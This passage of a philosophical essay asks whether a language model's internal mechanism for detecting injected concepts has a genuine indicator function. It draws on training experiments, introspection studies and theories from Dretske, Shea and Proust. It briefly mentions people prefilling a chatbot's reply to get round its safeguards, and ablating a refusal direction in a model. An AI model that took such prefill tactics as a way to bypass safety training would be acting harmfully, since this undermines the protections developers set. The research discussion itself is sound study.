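−log sigmoid(β[log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂))]),

where y₁ is the preferred answer, y₂ is the rejected one, π is the probability the model gives an answer, π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before training, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

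The researchers then ran their own training on 5,000 pairs, starting from the supervised version except where the table says otherwise.

| Training | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| DPO | +14.4 ± 1.6 |
| DPO from the base model | +8.4 ± 1.4 |
| DPO with preferences shuffled at random | +0.6 ± 2.8 |
| DPO with preferences reversed | −21.8 ± 3.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers | −13.5 ± 3.6 |

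The shuffled control shows that the ability appears only when the preferences are consistent, so the form of the loss is not enough to produce it. Something about the preferred answers therefore explains why the ability appears. But shuffling removes every difference between preferred and rejected answers at once, so it can't show which difference matters.

The subject of the pairs doesn't seem to matter much. Leaving out any one of eight domains, such as mathematics, code or safety, still gave an advantage of at least 8.3 points. Macar and colleagues conclude that every domain is sufficient and none is necessary, but they also write in the caption of their results table that no single domain is sufficient. Multilingual data alone gave an advantage of 14.9 points, as much as all the domains together, while safety data alone gave only 3.8 ± 2.7 points.

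### Were there any injections in the training data?

Lindsey says the models never underwent concept injection during training. The OLMo experiment is even clearer, because the training that produced the ability used only pairs of texts, with no vectors added to the activations.

This training included no injections, so it can't have rewarded detecting them. Injections were constantly absent, so the monitor did not correlate with them during training, and they contributed nothing to its covariance with the reward. The monitor would have responded to an injection, but a response that never occurred can't explain how the weights changed.

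This leaves three possibilities. The monitor may be a by-product with no indicator function. It may have learned to indicate some other condition, of which an injection is a new instance. Or it may acquire the function of indicating injections only if later training rewards the reports. Which is most plausible depends partly on what the reports track.

### Sceptical readings of the reports

An injection may make a model more willing to affirm strange claims. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models. At many layers, an injected model that read about another model was as likely to say that the other model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where this didn't happen, Qwen3-235B claimed to feel that it had hands 29% of the time and agreed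 that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16% of the time. These rates were well below the rates for injected thoughts at the same layers, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models do detect something.

The researchers think the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time, whatever they had injected. Stopping the injection before the model began its answer hardly changed detection, but for injections at later layers it greatly reduced how often the model mentioned the right concept. In an earlier version of the paper, they also argued that the models had direct access to their own states, because the models reported injections in themselves more often than in another model. They lost confidence in this argument when a longer prompt about the model itself also lowered detection.

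Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that information about an injected concept can survive. They injected one of nine concepts, then read at an intermediate layer which concept the model chose from a list. In the best condition, the choice carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the concept. They accept Lederman and Mahowald's reply that this may show only that the effects of an injection persist, not that the model recognises them.

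Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether the reports concern internal changes. They added a condition in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but its activations were unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported this as an injected thought. Even when "prompt manipulation" was a third possible answer, the models couldn't reliably distinguish it from injection. With one wording, Llama identified 40% of real injections correctly and labelled 38% as prompt manipulation. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have not tested whether their hidden signal would do better, but their results suggest a similar limit. With the explanatory document, Qwen was at least as accurate when the prompt wrongly said that the researchers had fine-tuned its weights.

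Singh and colleagues also point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever activity exceeded a threshold. Its reports might be reliable even if the rule did not represent the activity as the model's own. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that evidence from other kinds of test is mixed too. One fine-tuned model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But models' grammar judgements matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

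### A by-product

A doctor can use the sound of a heartbeat to detect a faulty valve, but that isn't the sound's function. The reports of injected thoughts could be similar. Many of the gates are normally active just before or during negative answers. Preference training may have strengthened them because it rewarded the model for denying things that were false. An injection might then disturb the network enough to weaken the denial. The gates could still have the function of indicating that the right answer is no, and the carriers could have functions to do with geology or interjections. But nothing in the network would have the function of indicating injections, so its "yes" would be correct by luck.

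The denials about hands and the cow support this explanation, since an injection weakened them too. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, injections also raised the probability of "yes" by up to 26 points on questions the model often got wrong anyway, such as whether snakes have eyelids. But answers to plain factual questions hardly changed, so an injection doesn't weaken every denial.

The monitor also isn't just a failure of the model's tendency to refuse. Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals and repeated the test with weaker injections. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose only from 0% to 7.3%. The main gate kept its usual pattern of response. Refusal training had apparently suppressed much of the monitor's ability. The monitor could still be a by-product, because by-products can be complicated and reliable.

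### A monitor for something else

Lindsey suggests that the mechanism detects activations that are unexpected in context, and says that it must have developed for some other purpose. "Must" is too strong, since the mechanism could be a by-product that serves no purpose, but a mismatch between internal state and context could be useful to monitor.

In another experiment, Lindsey made Claude's reply the single word "bread" and asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had injected the concept of bread into its activations before the reply, Claude more often said that it had meant the word. Injecting the concept after the reply had no such effect, so Claude seems to compare the reply with its earlier activations. Training could well have rewarded this comparison, because people often write part of a chatbot's reply themselves to get round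 its safeguards, and developers train Claude to resist this tactic.

However, this experiment worked best at a layer just over halfway through the network, while reports of injected thoughts were best about two thirds of the way through, so the mechanisms may differ. Singh and colleagues' results also don't fit a mismatch monitor very well. A model that has just read that it is obsessed with sushi should have sushi in its activations, so there is no mismatch to report. A monitor that detects anything unusual would explain those reports better, but it should also respond to visible oddities. When Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's "Ok" in the conversation with an out-of-place word such as "Bread", without an injection, the model gave no false alarms.

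The monitor may also track something closer to confidence. Macar and colleagues found a direction in the activations that partly separates the concepts Gemma detects from those it misses. One end favours words such as "facts" and "knowledge", and the other favours words such as "confused" and "ambiguous".

If training did recruit the monitor to indicate mismatches, an injection would be a real mismatch, just as a new kind of lamp would still be a light for the rat. The monitor would be right even when the model named the wrong concept. But the recruitment test requires that mismatches occurred in the preference data, that the monitor responded to them and that its response helped to produce the preferred answers. Nobody has shown any of this. The results for different domains only narrow down what training could have rewarded, since it must have been present in mathematics, code and multilingual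 text.

### A function from later training

Macar and colleagues also trained the model to report injections. They kept all its weights fixed and learned a single bias vector, which they added to the output of one layer on every trial. The training examples covered 400 concepts, and the target answer was "Yes" with the concept's name after an injection and "No" without one. On 100 new concepts, the vector raised the detection rate by 75 points and the rate of both detecting and naming the concept by 55 points, still with no false alarms.

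Here training included injections and rewarded reports of them, but a calculation shows why this might not be enough for recruitment. Suppose the probability of "yes" is p = sigmoid(wc + b), where c is 1 when the monitor is active and 0 otherwise, w is fixed at 4, and training changes only b. With the usual loss, b changes in proportion to E[y − p], where y is 1 on injection trials and 0 on the others. If half the trials have an injection, b ends at −2 whether the monitor is active on 90% of injection trials and 10% of the others, or on half of each. In both cases the network comes to output "yes" more often when the monitor is active, so the monitor's correlation with injections does not explain the change.

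A real bias vector contains thousands of numbers and acts through many later layers, so it can also change how strongly the carriers affect the answer. That change could depend on the correlation. Macar and colleagues think the vector mainly makes the model report more assertively, using components it already had. The case for recruitment is stronger when training can change the circuit's own connections. Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa report fine-tuning a model in this way until it detected up to 95.5% of injections with no false alarms. If its monitor gained influence because its activity correlated with injections, it acquired the function of indicating them during that training, whatever its function was before.

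### How to tell them apart

Researchers could start by holding the gates at their normal activity while the model does ordinary tasks, such as correcting its own mistakes or disowning words that someone else put in its reply. If the model gets worse only at reporting injections, the monitor is probably a by-product. If it also gets worse at the ordinary tasks, the monitor helps with them, but this wouldn't show why training produced it.

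Retraining could test whether mismatches between activations and context help to explain the monitor. Researchers could repeat DPO from OLMo's supervised version after removing the pairs in which the model's activations fit the context worst, instead of removing a subject such as mathematics. A second run would remove the same number of pairs at random. If the ability to detect injections disappeared only in the first run, that would suggest the mismatches matter. Researchers could also calculate how much the response to mismatches contributed to the gradient at each step, as in the worked example. A contribution near zero throughout would suggest that the monitor is a by-product.

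Researchers would still need to distinguish the condition the monitor detects from others that occur with it. Singh and colleagues propose testing a supposed detector of interventions on cases where its cue occurs without an intervention, and on cases where an intervention occurs without the cue. For a mismatch monitor, researchers could inject the concept of bread into a conversation about baking, where it fits, and the concept of silk into the same conversation, where it doesn't. To learn which condition training selected, they would have to vary these cases in the training data as well as in the test.

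As with confidence training, the control for the bias vector should be a second vector trained with the "Yes" and "No" targets shuffled between trials. If detection rose only with the correct targets, there would be good reason to say that the trained monitor has the function of indicating injections.

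## Does it matter that the monitored condition lies inside the network?

The light in the Skinner box, the bird's red pellets and the touch on the sea slug's siphon are all outside the animal's nervous system, but a monitor of failed searches tracks something inside its own network. Butlin's first condition requires a correlation with a feature of the environment, so a strict reader could say that no monitor passes the recruitment test.

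The rest of the test doesn't depend on where the condition is. An experimenter could give a rat food for pressing a lever only while its heart is beating fast. If some state of the rat's brain correlates with a fast heartbeat, learning could connect that state to pressing just as it connected C. The heart is inside the rat but outside its brain, and learning would work the same way if the food depended on activity in another part of the brain, which the experimenter could record with an electrode. The gradient calculation for the worked example also used an inner condition, F, and needed no special step. For a single unit, the rest of the network is part of the environment. The indicator and the condition must be different states, since every state correlates perfectly with itself.

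The philosopher Rosa Cao makes a similar point about functions in general in a comment on Sebastián and Artiga's paper *Information and Metacognition*. Animals mostly have to deal with things outside them, so most of their representations are about those things. But sometimes a system has to deal with its own states, for example to revise them or limit their influence, and Cao thinks the relevant functions are then directed at those states. A network that abstains after a failed search limits the influence of its own bad guess.

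### A steadier correlation

An inner condition can be easier to track than an outer one. Sebastián and Artiga observe that states usually carry more information about their near causes than about distant ones. In their example, earlier brain states for movement and colour help produce a later state for moving red objects. If the brain mistakes a stationary red object for a moving one, the later state matches the earlier states rather than the object.

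Whether the monitored condition lies inside the network can matter most when the inputs change. Suppose a unit N is active for 94% of questions with an unusual name and 6% of the others. In training, unusual names are as strongly associated with failed searches as obscure novels were in the earlier example, so N's record matches that of the monitor c. After the network's release, people start asking about forgotten novels with plain titles and famous novels with strange ones. Half the searches still fail, but an unusual name now appears in only 70% of the failed searches and in 30% of the successful ones. The table gives the results, including the average reward for abstaining whenever the unit is active and answering otherwise.

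| Unit | Active on failed and successful searches in training | Reward in training | Active on failed and successful searches after release | Reward after release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| c, computed from the search | 90% and 10% | 0.40 | 90% and 10% | 0.40 |
| N, computed from the name | 90% and 10% | 0.40 | 68% and 32% | 0.18 |

The new questions changed which names go with failed searches, but not how c is connected to the search. A similarly stable connection may explain why the betting network that Pasquali and colleagues trained on random patterns could still bet sensibly on strings of letters. Its comparators measured the first network's error whatever the input was.

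There is some evidence that brains use signals of this kind. In a post titled *How does metacognition work*, Joëlle Proust discusses the feeling of knowing a name that one can't yet retrieve. The feeling can't come from inspecting the stored name, because people sometimes have it strongly when the fragments they have recalled are wrong. Proust argues that it comes from the activity of the search itself. She cites single-neuron recordings from rats making perceptual decisions. The signs of the rats' uncertainty included how soon the neural activity began and how strong and coherent it was. These signs weren't related to information about the stimulus or to recent rewards.

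Proust also mentions that the psychologist Robert Hampton counts behaviour as metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking, only if the information that controls it is not present in the stimulus. A person who switches on the light in a dark hall may have learned to respond to darkness, without assessing how well she can see. By this standard N does not qualify as metacognition, because the unusual name is in the question, but the monitor c could.

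But a monitor can be close to a condition without correlating steadily with it. The Welsh question, a new kind of input, set off the monitor during a successful search even though the monitor was close to that search. Cao adds that a later state in the visual system can correlate better with an object than with any one earlier state. People recognise a cup from many angles and in many kinds of light, so many different earlier states lead to the same later one. Searches may also fail in many ways. The network may find no name, find several that compete, or settle on the wrong one. A monitor computed from only one of these failures will miss the others, even if it responds reliably to that one.

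### Training sees only success

As the gradient formula showed, a failed search affects training only through its link with the reward. If c and r are unrelated once we know whether the search failed, their covariance is

P(F)(1 − P(F)) × D × G,

where D is again the monitor's average activity on failed searches minus that on successful ones, and G is the same difference in the average reward for answering. In the original example this gives 0.25 × 0.8 × (−2) = −0.40, as before.

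If a fifth of the guesses after failed searches are right, and a twentieth of the answers after successful searches are wrong, G is −0.6 − 0.9 = −1.5, and the covariance shrinks to −0.30. If guesses were right as often as retrieved answers, G would be zero and so would the covariance, which would then produce no read-out even for a perfect monitor. D measures how well the monitor tracks the inner state and G measures how much that state matters to success, but training depends only on their product.

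But the same is true of the light in the Skinner box. The rat learned about the light only because food depended on it, and when every press brings food, G is zero for the light as well. So if the link with success is a reason to deny that the monitor indicates an inner condition, it is also a reason to deny that C indicates the light. The cases differ in that the light doesn't produce the food, whereas a failed search produces the wrong answer that training penalises. The failed search may therefore seem to be merely the means by which the monitor tracks wrong answers.

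The monitor might therefore indicate an unusual name, a failed search or an answer that would be wrong. Cao mentions Shea's test for such cases, which is to consider what would have happened otherwise and so find which correlation helps the system do its task. When the name is unusual but the search succeeds, abstaining forgoes a reward, so tracking unusual names helps only insofar as they coincide with failed searches. But abstaining also forgoes a reward when the search fails and a guess would have been right, which favours wrong answers over failed searches. *Decoupling Accuracy from Fitness* (de Sá Pereira, 2023) explains an example of Dretske's that supports the same conclusion. A simple speedometer registers how fast the axle turns, but it represents the car's speed because its designers built it for that. However, nobody designed the monitor to track wrong answers, and it correlates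 with them only because it correlates with failed searches. Condition three also doesn't require that only one candidate pass, so a failed search can pass the test even if a wrong answer does too.

### Representing a representation

One fairly well-understood brain signal may represent a condition inside the brain. In *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, Shea (2014) argues that certain dopamine neurons represent something about another representation. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from such neurons in monkeys that had learned to expect fruit juice about a second after a cue such as a flash of light. The neurons fired in a burst at the cue but didn't respond to the juice that followed. They also fired in a burst when juice came without the cue. When the cue came without juice, their firing dropped below its usual level when the juice was due.

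This pattern fits the prediction error in the kind of learning that DQN also uses. The neurons cannot simply be responding to reward, because they did not respond to rewards that the monkey expected. In the simplest case, the prediction error is r − V, where r is the reward received and V is the brain's estimate of the reward for that action. If the estimate is 5 drops and 8 arrive, the error is +3.

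Shea gives the error signal two contents: that the estimate differs from the current reward by a certain amount, and an instruction to revise the estimate up or down in proportion. Both concern what the estimate represents. Shea counts the signal as a representation of a representation only if a representational property appears in the conditions under which the signal is correct. For example, saying that a dot-matrix printer printed a price tag describes only the tag's physical form, while saying that the price on it is more than you planned to spend concerns its content. The error signal meets Shea's requirement because +3 is correct only if the estimate stands for 5 drops, whatever pattern of firing the brain uses to store it.

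A system that represents its own representations can be very simple. According to *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, Shea's error signal concerns just a single estimate of the reward for some behaviour, and the system has no component that represents causes. Nor does it need a concept of a representation. But the example doesn't show that learning can give a state this kind of content, because the error signal drives learning and evolution presumably connected it to the estimates it changes. If Shea is right, a signal can represent an inner condition, but a trained monitor would still have to get its function from its own history.

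Proust's account makes it doubtful that every monitor would meet Shea's condition. She calls it a "vehicle theory" because the brain predicts success from the activity that carries a thought, without inspecting what the thought is about. Suppose the pattern for an author's name has a strength between 0 and 1, and a monitor is active when the strength is below 0.3. If the monitor's only function is to indicate low strength, it is correct whenever the strength is below 0.3, whatever the pattern stands for. This is like the remark about the printer. When a pattern for the wrong author forms with a strength of 0.9, the monitor stays inactive and has made no mistake, so it doesn't meet Shea's condition.

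But a monitor that responds to low strength could have a different function. In training, a strong pattern was useful only when it stood for the right author. If the monitor acquired its read-out because low strength correlated with the absence of a correct name, its function may be to indicate that absence. Its inactivity when the strong pattern for the wrong author formed would then have been an error, and its correctness condition would include a representational property. The way a monitor is computed therefore doesn't settle whether it meets Shea's condition. The comparators in the betting networks are a clearer case, because they measured how far a network's copy of an input differed from the input. If the copy represents the input, they indicate its inaccuracy, much as the dopamine signal does for an estimate of reward. But the designers gave them that function.

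A monitor that fails Shea's condition can still have an indicator function, just as a fuel gauge represents fuel although fuel represents nothing. It may also count as metacognitive. Carruthers and Williams (2019) hold that metacognition must in some way represent the process it controls, but one reading they consider requires only perception-like monitoring of the process, without concepts. A monitor of the strength of a search could meet this requirement.

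### Why Dretske rejected an inner scanner

In *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), Dretske argued that introspection is a form of displaced perception, which means finding out about one thing by perceiving another, and doesn't involve an inner sense. A pilot, for example, learns the aircraft's altitude by looking at a gauge. *Privileged Access to Information* applies this idea to the experience of seeing a red flower. To find out what the experience is like, a person looks at the flower and sees its colour. She also believes that the flower would not look this way unless her experience were of a certain kind. From these she infers what her experience is like, without looking inward.

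Skokowski describes Dretske's argument that a taster asked to describe the experience of tasting a wine has only the wine to attend to. Introspection seems to add no feeling of its own, and Dretske takes this as evidence that it involves no internal scanner. He also says that representational systems function to supply information "about the world, not about themselves", which would rule out monitors of any kind.

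Armstrong and Lycan have an answer to both points. The wine example shows at most that a scanner has no feeling of its own, and a scanner could do its job without one. On the second point, Skokowski suggests that a defender of inner scanning could say that the senses already supply information about the world, so we hardly need a second set of abilities for that. The natural function of introspective representations would then be to indicate other mental representations.

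The failed search makes this answer more convincing. Someone who has forgotten who wrote a novel could look at its cover, but she would learn the author's name from it, not that she had forgotten it. Dretske could reply that she tries to recall the name and notices that none comes to mind. But she is then noticing a fact about her own memory, and she doesn't learn it by perceiving an external object, such as a flower or wine. Displaced perception may still be right about experiences, which Dretske designed it to explain.

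Networks could also do something like displaced perception. A network that abstains because N is active detects its own failed search indirectly, from the name in the question. In people, Dretske's connecting belief links the two, while in the network, training has provided the link. This works only as long as unusual names go with failed searches.

Dretske also objects to all theories that explain consciousness by higher-level representations. Children don't understand that they represent things until they are three or four, but two-year-olds are surely conscious. This is a problem for a theory that requires thoughts about one's own mind. It is less of a problem for Armstrong and Lycan if Shea is right, because monkeys and rodents also have prediction errors, and a child could have internal scanners long before having any concept of them.

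### Closer to belief than to perception?

In the same book, Dretske ties the difference between experiences and beliefs to the difference between evolved and learned functions. Skokowski gives the example of a child and an adult who look at a tree from the same angle, the child seeing a tree for the first time. They have the same experience, but only the adult believes that it is a tree. The experience represents what the senses evolved to indicate, while the belief gets its content from learning. Dretske compares this learning to marking the dial of a speedometer. The needle's position already varies with the car's speed, but the driver can't make much use of it until someone adds the numbers. People can likewise see hundreds of colours although they have concepts for only a few dozen.

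Dretske applied this division to people and animals, and extending it to networks is an inference. If it holds for them, a monitor recruited by learning is closer to a belief about oneself than to an inner perception. This fits Dretske's view that introspective knowledge is an acquired representation. He also called the rat's state C a proto-belief, and the monitor c got its influence in the same way as C did.

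This would limit what inner-sense theorists can take from trained monitors. They can use recruitment to explain how a scanner acquires its function and how it can make errors. But they also compare the scanner to the eyes and ears, and on Dretske's division a learned function doesn't support that comparison. A recruited monitor would better fit David Rosenthal's theory, on which a state is conscious when a person is aware of being in it. Sebastián and Artiga class the higher-order states in Rosenthal's theory as belief-like, and those in Armstrong's and Lycan's as perception-like.

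There are good reasons to resist the inference. On Dretske's account, beliefs involve concepts, and a unit such as c doesn't need a concept of a search or of failure. If its activity rises and falls by degrees, it is more like the needle on the unmarked dial. Proust thinks that feelings of knowing also vary by degrees, which suits them to guiding flexible action, and she distinguishes them from propositions about one's own mind.

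The line between evolved and learned functions may also be too blurred to support the division. Seager (1997), in *Fred Dretske, Naturalizing the Mind*, suggests that evolution could produce systems whose function includes changing their own functions. A sense that adjusts its precision would be more efficient than one with every level of precision built in from the start. One example Seager gives is the hypothesis that women's sense of smell becomes much more sensitive during pregnancy, which would protect the fetus from toxins in food. Sustained use can also change a sense. If what a sense represents can change in this way during a person's life, a state isn't a belief merely because its present function arose after birth.

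Networks trained by gradient descent have no evolved functions, so the division would class everything they learn with beliefs, including units in an image classifier that respond to edges. Because it would treat an edge detector and a judgement about pandas alike, the division can't show that c is more like a belief than like a perception. Treating pretraining as the network's evolution and fine-tuning as its learning wouldn't help, because both change a single network through feedback on its own outputs.

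Together, these reasons count strongly against calling the monitor a belief, but they don't show that it is a perception. An inner-sense theorist can accept Dretske's account of learned functions and reject his division between experience and belief, because the recruitment test doesn't depend on that division. The theorist would then need another reason to think that the monitor represents perceptually, such as its graded activity or its direct causal connection to the search.

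Whatever the answer, an indicator function doesn't by itself make a state conscious on any of these views. For Dretske, an evolved representation can be an experience only if learning can turn it into a belief. Skokowski illustrates this with zero-crossings, mathematical features of an image that help to locate edges. The visual system may have evolved states that indicate them, but learning can't turn these states into beliefs, and nobody experiences zero-crossings. Seager also holds that a representational function isn't enough to make a representation an experience. For Armstrong and Lycan, a scanner can make the state it represents conscious, but the scanner's own state would need a further scanner to be conscious. The represented state must also be a mental state, which is why the light on the sewage system doesn't make the system conscious. Rosenthal requires awareness of oneself as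 being in the state, and c could indicate failed searches perfectly without providing that awareness. Proust thinks that unconscious mechanisms help to control thinking much as they correct an expert typist's errors.
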